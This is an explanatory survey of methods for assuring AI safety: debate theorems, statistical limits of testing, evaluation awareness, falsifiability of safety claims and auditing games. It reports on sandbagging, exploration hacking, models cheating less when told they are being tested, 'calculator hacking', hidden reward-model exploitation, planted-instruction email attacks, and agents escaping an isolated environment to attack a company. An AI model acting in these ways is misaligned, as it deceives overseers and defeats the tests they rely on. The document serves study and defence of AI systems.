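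The no-coincidence principle serves here as the hardness assumption. It holds that whenever something happens that a heuristic argument makes very unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. The best evidence comes from number theory. After sampling Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warned that their own bias might have affected the figure. Another example, from the Alignment Research Center, assigns +1 to each whole number with an even number of prime factors and −1 to each with an odd number. If these signs behave like independent coin tosses, their sum up to x should be roughly as small as √x. A precise version of this prediction is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the computer-checked proof by Alpöge and Claude in November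 2026 confirmed it, though without showing that the signs are independent in every respect.

Networks may be harder to explain than prime numbers. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, there could be an explanation that nobody can find. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a realistic network, so the principle has been tested far less in the cases that matter for AI than the difficulty of factoring has been in cryptography.

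### Debate

A developer could also prove something about the game that trains a network, without explaining how the network itself works. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue about an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, even on questions that the judge could not answer alone.

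*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a guarantee of this kind. Suppose that answering a question takes T steps, some of which are human judgements, such as whether a study of caffeine has a clear flaw. One debater writes out all the steps, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs computing time proportional to at most T log T, not much more than the task itself takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed to judge the debate does not grow with T.

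Human judges disagree with one another, so the researchers also prove a theorem in which each judgement is partly random. The theorem further assumes that changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, for some small K. The number of judgements required grows with K². If small errors add up over the task, K can be as large as T, the number of steps, and the judge would do better to check every step. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. (A version the researchers checked in Lean has different constants.) Like asymptotic proofs in cryptography, the theorem establishes how the number of judgements grows, but not whether that number is practical.

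The debaters must also write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. Debates are much shorter if the debaters split a claim into parts, pick one part to argue about, and repeat this until the question is easy. But this allows "obfuscated arguments". Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the honest debater cannot show which interval claim is false, because neither can solve the factoring problem that RSA's security relies on.

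### Winning without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest debater does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she considers too high or too low, and they repeat the process on it. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice's reward grows with the size of the error she finds. If she has hidden one false subclaim among q and cannot locate it herself, Bob can give each a 1/q chance of being false, which leaves her very little to gain.

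The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice earns at least a certain payoff against any Bob, however powerful. Second, for every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the probability that she is right. This Bob makes a limited number of calls to Alice's strategy. So if training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice plays her best strategy against a Bob who responds well, her answers are right with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a chosen error level.

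This result requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim in some suitable way of splitting the problem. The split must also be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe, for some small ρ. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most studies support it, and two thirds do. Reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support it, overturning any one of them reverses the majority, so ρ = 50. An argument that needs all of its 100 premises has ρ = 100.

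The theorem's upper limit on the computing Bob needs is also very high. It contains the factor 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or about one in four million for ρ = 4 and d = 10. Bob has to keep any gain from lying smaller than this payoff, and the limit on his computing grows with the inverse square of that gain, which multiplies it by more than 10¹³. Bob may need much less computing in practice.

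The first published version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that they then developed with Brown-Cohen. In this protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which makes her lose, or picks a subclaim at random using suitable probabilities. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of those she cites do not, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one. Over d rounds, his chance of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ.

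Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, Bob needs roughly a million debates to catch a lie, whereas splitting each claim into 99 parts over ten rounds produces about 10²⁰ final subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

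Stability resembles a hardness assumption in these theorems, but if it fails, the protocols reject Alice's argument, so the developer loses a useful answer but does not accept a false one. Safety depends more on the assumption that people judge the final subclaims correctly. The experimental evidence on debate is mixed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments up to 2025 and finds that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but that this had not carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training made models less likely to earn high scores by exploiting an AI judge, but it leaves to future work the tasks without automatic scoring, where developers most need debate.

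### From theorem to trained model

None of these theorems shows that training will find the strategies it describes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on debate should focus on learning, because a protocol that can certify an answer may still fail to teach a model to produce it.

Buhl and colleagues tried to bridge this gap by sketching a safety case for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre and uses the paper only if it passes several debates. The sketch partly avoids the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that such cases look for problems only after development,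 because its central evidence is a theory of how to train the agent.

The argument has four main claims, and theorems support only parts of the first two:

| Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that efficient good strategies exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | Evidence that the agent has not held back |
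| An agent that plays this well is mostly honest | A proof about the protocol, and trial debates with human judges | Evidence of stability, and a way to rule out shared human biases |
| It stays mostly honest in use | Continued debate training on its real work | A method for uses where even a few errors are too many |
| A few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Isolation, resets and checks on the final paper | A demonstration that these limits hold for a real system |

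The assumption that the agent has not held back is the weakest. A model might deliberately avoid a good strategy so that training does not reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to rule this out robustly. They think it is the main way for training to miss the best strategies, but call this view "mostly a hunch". Their ideas include keeping Alice fixed while training Bob further to see whether her reward falls, and using heuristic arguments to predict why training stopped improving. ARC cannot yet apply such arguments to networks like these. The assumption therefore has nothing like the record of failed attacks that supports AES. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument from their sketch.

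Even a completed version would not suit every system. It allows a small share of wrong answers, which is tolerable only where a few errors cannot do serious damage. It could not support the retailer's claim, which allows no leaks. Buhl and colleagues write that for high-stakes uses, a developer would need a guarantee that the model's good behaviour in training will continue afterwards, and they have only initial ideas for how to get one.

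## How much safety can testing demonstrate?

A developer who cannot prove that a model will keep behaving well can still run it many times and count the failures. Estimating from that count how often the model will fail in use requires several assumptions, any of which may be false. Even if they are all true, the number of trials limits how low a failure rate the developer can demonstrate when no trial fails.

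### Three divided by n

Suppose the retailer runs its customer-service agent through n test sessions and finds no leaks. Suppose also that the sessions are independent and are a random sample of real use, with the same probability p of a leak in each. The probability of n clean sessions is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the tests rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is where:

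(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, so pn ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3, and the upper bound on the leak rate is:

p ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 clean sessions, the leak rate could still be as high as 100 per million sessions. To lower that bound to one per million, the retailer would need three million clean sessions. A single leak during the tests would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of sessions tested.

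The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But the bound can also be too low if the trials are not independent. If the retailer wrote 300 scripts and ran 100 rewordings of each, and the agent handles all versions of a script alike, it has in effect run only 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. The bound is also too low if the retailer's checking program misses leaks. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

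### Very low failure rates

Engineers ran into this limit long ago with aircraft, which are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is not excessive, because a critical system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

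In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such a test would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also notes that very high reliability is difficult to show by statistical testing.

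The limit remains even when testers fix the faults they find. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the system's estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Running time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to failure had grown less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so the testers need another long run without failures afterwards. A developer who retrains a language model after finding a leak needs the same, since the training may change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

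AI developers have an advantage in testing because they can run many copies of an agent at once, which makes a million test conversations feasible. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could demonstrate extreme reliability in 16 days if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. But deployed AI models receive inputs far more often. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures daily.

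### What earlier evidence adds

The 3/n bound ignores everything the developer knew before testing. Littlewood and Strigini include this knowledge with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it. In their model, the probability that a system runs for a further t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is:

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The numbers a and b describe the observer's belief before testing. An observer who starts with no knowledge has a = 1 and b = 0, and after t₀ hours without failure gives the system a 50% chance of lasting another t₀ hours. If a = 1 and b is larger, the observer's median time to first failure is b hours before the tests and b + t₀ hours afterwards. A thousand hours without failure add only a thousand hours to the median. To conclude after those tests that the median is a million hours, the observer must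 have started with a median of 999,000 hours.

A proof is one possible source of such a strong belief. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the retailer's permission layer makes leaks impossible and a 10% chance that it has a flaw. If the flaw would leak a record in one session per thousand, 30,000 clean sessions reduce the probability that it exists from 10% to about one in 100 trillion. If it would leak a record in one session per million, the same sessions reduce that probability only to 9.7%. Testing can therefore expose a false assumption in the proof, but only if the assumption causes frequent leaks.

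A developer's good record is weaker evidence. If all n of its previous products were safe, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being safe. After ten successes, that is 11/12. Littlewood and Strigini add that this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product resembles the old ones and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

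### Do the trials resemble use?

The most informative comparison of test results with behaviour in use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. They had a new model write the next reply, counted the misbehaviour and used the count to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates.

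They compared this method with a standard test that uses prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the standard test predicted only 7. No model gave an unsafe answer to the standard test's prompts about extremism, but in real use the rate of extremist content went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 with its successors.

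The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute the error to differences between the test software and the real product, and estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced their largest error to a factor of about 2.5. The method was also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

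An error of this size matters more than most statistical refinements. If the retailer's tests understated leaks by a factor of 21, its upper bound on the leak rate after 30,000 clean sessions would be 1 in 476 instead of 1 in 10,000. The retailer also has to test the complete agent, not just the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that adding the same software around two models raised one model's score to the maximum on one measure but left the other's unchanged.

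### Attackers do not sample at random

The 3/n bound does not apply to an attacker, who searches for an input that works and then reuses it. A phrase that makes the agent leak records might never occur in a billion ordinary sessions, but an attacker could use it in every session.

Unreliable attacks can succeed too, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may answer a request that it normally refuses. By the same calculation as before, an attack that works one time in 100 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. Jones and colleagues found that the overall chance of a harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

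Developers therefore also hire people to attack their systems, or use other models to search for weaknesses. When these testers find none, the developer learns that a certain amount of effort was not enough, but cannot calculate a failure rate from this. Jones and colleagues note that such testing can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by searching in the wrong place. Cryptographers have proved, under standard hardness assumptions, that some deliberately planted flaws are undetectable by any efficient test that examines only a model's inputs and outputs.

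### Did the testers get the model's best effort?

Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can write a working cyberattack. Developers use the results to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers' elicitation, their effort to bring out the most that the model can do, was poor.

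Li and colleagues measured how much elicitation can matter while studying whether models can tell tests from real use. An earlier study had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead searched a list of 20 questions for the combination that worked best for each model. The fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That gap is modest, but the task was simple classification. Testers of a long, complicated task have many more choices to get wrong, including the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts.

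A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered their questions honestly, an assumption they say nobody has tested. Trying harder to elicit a model's capabilities narrows the ordinary gap between what it shows in tests and what it can do, but may not help if the model is hiding its abilities.

### Tests that models recognise

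Models easily recognise most standard tests when asked. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour in tests and in real use, and asked it which were which. They also had separate runs of GPT-5.2 search the model's original reasoning for explicit remarks about being tested and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how its work will be checked or graded.

| Measure | Tests of alignment | Real use |
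|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9 to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning remarks on being tested | 1.2 to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 62 to 76% | 0.12% |

The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so only the unrecognised trials count as evidence. If it recognises 98.9% of the retailer's 30,000 sessions, 330 remain, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 110. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because models probably notice tests less often when nobody asks whether they are being tested, and noticing a test need not change what they do.

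There is growing but uneven evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The largest effect comes from a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. When a line was added telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result covers one task and an unusually blunt hint, and peralice calls it tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had accidental flaws, so a developer who used only obvious traps could underestimate how often it cheats.

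Other studies alter a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too.

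*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that telling models they were being tested greatly reduced the bias. The researchers infer that the models had not already suspected a test, because if they had, telling them should have made no difference. The finding also suggests that when a developer's tests are easy to recognise, the results may understate how biased a model is in ordinary use.

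The latest models seem to act more often on the suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, for which a judge model scored evidence from the model's internal activity. This evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

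Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) imitated a programming assistant at work inside an AI company and gave four models opportunities to sabotage safety research. On everyday programming tasks, the models could hardly distinguish the imitation from real use. Given one example of each, even the best model identified the test only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Souly and colleagues suggest this may be unavoidable, because developers seldom give models such high-stakes tasks outside tests. They add that it would matter less if the same tasks also occurred in real use, since the model would be equally suspicious there.

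Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. Souly and colleagues call this initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage in one of the models, an early version of Opus 4.5. They also warn that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident it won't get caught. More trials of the same kind would not help detect such a model.

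### Forecasting failures too rare to see

To get more information from each trial, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that a query produces a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They can measure even a tiny p because a language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it might write. They then study how the highest p grows with the number of queries, n. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with ln n, as extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, predicts for many distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n.

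For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million, and the worst of 1,000 has p = e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. A tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have p = e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, and the worst of 100,000 will have p = e⁻², or 13.5%. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

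The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. In a smaller experiment that counted any useful instructions as harmful, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

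These forecasts cover failures that the 3/n bound cannot rule out, but they require the extra assumption that the line continues beyond the data. The researchers checked this only up to about a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. They drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The method would probably miss a flaw that only a secret phrase triggers, because other queries would give no sign of it. The simulations by Williams and colleagues have a similar limit. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

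### Where testing is strong

Testing is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. A single confirmed leak refutes the retailer's claim that leaks never happen, whatever the testers assumed about independence or sampling, as long as the leak could also occur in real use. Tests find frequent failures quickly. If an agent changes the wrong customer's account in a quarter of the conversations where two customers share a name, testing 11 such conversations has a 96% chance of revealing the problem. Tests can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so the audit could have revealed it before the release.

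Tests can also support modest claims. About 300 test sessions without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at 1%, if the sessions resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. After release, the retailer can keep counting failures in real sessions, so it no longer has to simulate real use. If it checks a million randomly chosen sessions and finds no leaks, the bound falls to three in a million for that version of the agent under those conditions of use. But any failure found this way has already harmed a customer, so the method suits errors the retailer can correct, such as a wrong discount, better than the disclosure of a home address.

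## Can a claim that an AI system is safe be falsified?

A claim is falsifiable if one can say in advance what observation would refute it. The retailer's claim that its agent never leaks a record is falsifiable, because a single leak would refute it. But people also claim that a system is unsafe, or would be unsafe without some precaution. As Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, no observation could refute a claim of this kind.

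### Why precautions accumulate

One of Herley's examples is a six-character password for a bank account. Suppose the bank warns that somebody will guess it. If an attacker guesses it tomorrow, the bank was right. If ten years pass without a break-in, the bank can reply that the guess is still to come. Without a deadline, the prediction can come true but can never turn out false. (Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.)

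The same applies to the rule that a secure password needs more than six characters. To refute it, someone would have to observe that nobody will ever guess a particular shorter password, which is impossible. One successful guess, however, would refute the claim that 40 random characters are enough. Observation can therefore refute a claim that a precaution is sufficient, but not a claim that it is necessary.

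As a result, new attacks can justify adding precautions, but no observation can justify dropping one. The precautions can become impossible to follow all at once. For example, using a different password for every account stops a theft at one site from spreading to others, but someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

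Saying only that a precaution improves security does not make the claim falsifiable. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks, so equal outcomes do not show that lifeboats are useless. Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible difference. These must be definite, because if the condition is "a sufficiently motivated attacker", anyone can explain away a lack of difference by saying the attackers were not motivated enough.

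Suppose the retailer considers removing the filter on its agent's messages because it delays replies. If it ran the agent without the filter for a year and saw no leaks, that would not refute the claim that the filter is necessary, since an attack might come in the second year. After an incident, the retailer might add a second model to review each message and a ban on attachments, and for the same reason it could never justify removing either. It can avoid this by making a narrower claim, such as that the agent leaks less often with the filter than without it when incoming emails contain planted instructions to forward records. If 10,000 tests with such emails show no difference, the filter does little or nothing against that attack.

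Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a blog post about the paper, accepts most of the argument but objects that people can still compare precautions by cost-effectiveness. Herley agreed in the comments but added that people also need to know when a lack of visible benefit means a precaution is a waste.

The asymmetry also has a mathematical form. A single input that makes a program fail proves it unsafe, but no single input can prove a program safe. Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that any automatic search for failures that eventually stops will miss the fault in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI that proposes the attacks. The theorem does not give the share of programs that a search gets wrong and, like Rice's theorem, it still allows proofs about particular programs. Kang and Kim apply it to a July 2026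 incident in which OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. About 700 of the agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### Public challenges in cryptography

Cryptographers have a similar problem, because nobody can observe that factoring is hard. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, Naor proposed judging a hardness assumption by how easily someone could show it to be false. Supporters of an assumption publish a puzzle, open to anyone, that people can solve if the assumption is false. The RSA numbers, one of which Weis factored with Claude in September 2026, are puzzles of this kind.

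A typical assumption is that no attacker with a given amount of computing time succeeds with probability above ε. Naor defines three classes by the cost of producing the puzzle and checking a solution:

- An assumption is *efficiently falsifiable* if the cost grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.
- It is *falsifiable* if the cost may grow with 1/ε itself.
- It is *somewhat falsifiable* if the checker may also have to run the attacker's program, so that the cost depends on the program's running time too.

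In each case, the resources required may be any polynomial in these quantities and the size of the problem. If ε is one in a million, 1/ε is a million, but the base-2 logarithm of 1/ε is about 20.

The assumption that factoring is hard is efficiently falsifiable. Naor's organiser publishes a hash function and a target value, and the solver may factor any product of two primes that hashes to the target. Anyone can check a solution by multiplication. This gives the solver millions of products to choose from while keeping the puzzle short. The solver needs that choice because the assumption is already false if attackers can factor two in a million products of random primes, and a single published product would almost certainly not be one of those.

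In the RSA problem, the solver receives numbers N, e and s, where N is a product of two primes, and must find a number a such that aᵉ leaves remainder s when divided by N. The hash method fails here because a solver could choose an N that makes the problem easy, such as a prime, and the organiser could not detect this from a. With factoring, the organiser can check that the product has the right form from the two primes in the answer. For RSA, the organiser must instead publish a list of roughly 1/ε problems, so the RSA assumption is falsifiable but, as far as Naor could tell, not efficiently falsifiable.

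In the Difference RSA problem, an attacker must find numbers x and y such that xᵉ − yᵉ leaves a given remainder D when divided by N. She may first see as many other solutions as she has time for, choosing x in each. A published puzzle cannot include these solutions because nobody knows in advance which values of x she will choose. The organiser has to run her program and supply solutions as it requests them, so the assumption that the problem is hard is only somewhat falsifiable.

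The knowledge-of-exponent assumption fits none of the classes. Everyone knows two numbers g and h = gˣ, but x is secret. All calculations use remainders modulo a large prime. Anyone can pick a number z and compute the pair gᶻ and hᶻ. The assumption is that no other way to produce such a pair is feasible, so whoever produces one must know z. A program that outputs these pairs without revealing z refutes the assumption only if no comparable program could output the same pairs together with z, and failing to find one does not show that none exists.

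These classes measure how easily people could discover that an assumption is false, not how likely it is to be true. The assumption that AES is secure is only somewhat falsifiable, because attackers may choose the messages they see encrypted. Yet the assumption has survived decades of attacks, and Naor acknowledges that the classification does not take such a record into account.

### Which AI safety claims could be challenges?

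Some claims about the software around an AI model would make good challenges. For example, anyone could refute the claim that Lean accepts only valid proofs by getting it to accept a proof of a contradiction. Kang and Kim report that an OpenAI agent found two ways to do this. Both used the same fault, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

The retailer could set a challenge for the whole agent by storing a fake customer record containing a random 128-bit code, publishing the hash of the code and offering a prize to anyone who can extract the code. Checking an entry takes a fraction of a second, and nobody could win by guessing. But contestants will adapt their messages to the agent's replies, so the retailer has to keep the agent running for them, much as the organiser has to supply examples for Difference RSA.

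A winner would refute the retailer's claim, but a lack of winners would provide little evidence about other kinds of leaks. For instance, the agent might still confuse two customers with the same name. Naor requires that somebody can solve the puzzle if the assumption is false, and the retailer cannot show that its fake record meets this requirement.

Published safety claims are often harder to test than this. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante et al., 2026) collected 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards (the reports developers publish with their models) for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test only 29 by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned the model's internal workings or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat. A standard set of harmful requests covered 17 of the 29, and for nine of those, a harmful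 answer would count against the claim.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests, but after rewording the requests, the researchers found counterexamples to six of the nine claims. AI judges had flagged 312 apparent failures, but human reviewers confirmed only 19, so apparent refutations need checking too.

Some of the refutations are also debatable. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8's reluctance to answer some questions "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues got the model to list ethnic slurs and counted this as a counterexample, but Anthropic was describing results on one question-answering benchmark. A more precise claim would have avoided the dispute. Herley and van Oorschot note that having to state what would refute a claim forces people to clarify it.

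Safety arguments for advanced models often depend on one of three claims, which differ greatly in how easily anyone could refute them.

The claim "the model cannot do X" is the easiest to refute, because one success is enough. If X is breaking into a test server, a computer can check the result. Challengers may also use better methods than the developer did to draw out the model's abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that training on a single correct example restored the full performance of models that other researchers had trained to underperform in tests. A public challenge is less suitable if X is making a biological weapon, because a solution would itself be dangerous.

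"Trained auditors would find a hidden objective" is a claim about a method. Researchers can test it by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it. As with Difference RSA, they have to run the whole procedure rather than just compare an answer with a published puzzle.

The claim "the model has no harmful goals" resembles the knowledge-of-exponent assumption because it concerns what produces the model's outputs. Good behaviour does not rule out a hidden harmful goal, and a harmful action may be a mistake. The developer can replace this claim with predictions about behaviour, for example that the model will not disable a monitoring system in a stated set of situations. These predictions are falsifiable, but they cover less than the original claim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a mathematical safety argument, similarly concedes that experiments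 can refute one of its assumptions but cannot establish it on their own.

To evaluate a safety claim, outsiders also need access to the relevant materials. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what they would need for different types of claim. For some types, this includes the reward model, a program that scores answers during training, which developers almost never release.

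### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed such games as a way to test audits. They trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams of auditors discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. An outside auditor who cannot see a developer's training data is in the same position as the team that failed.

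Researchers have since varied the auditors and the hidden problem. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the original game. Taylor and colleagues mixed sandbagging models with harmless ones that had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to see whether the auditors would raise false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to evade audits. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

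| Game | Auditors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three found the hidden objective |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | AI agents | Found the same objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Taylor and colleagues | One human team, with 160 person-hours and then 80 more in which it could train the models | Classified one of five models correctly, then two of five |
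| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent, for up to two hours | Classified all five models correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agents with ten guesses each | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using chat alone, or 58.0% with the best extra tool |

The team in Taylor and colleagues' game scored worse than it would have, on average, by tossing a coin for each model. In the first phase, it missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones. Treutlein and colleagues had more success with an easier problem, but their AI agent, working alone, flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious of about 2,100 transcripts.

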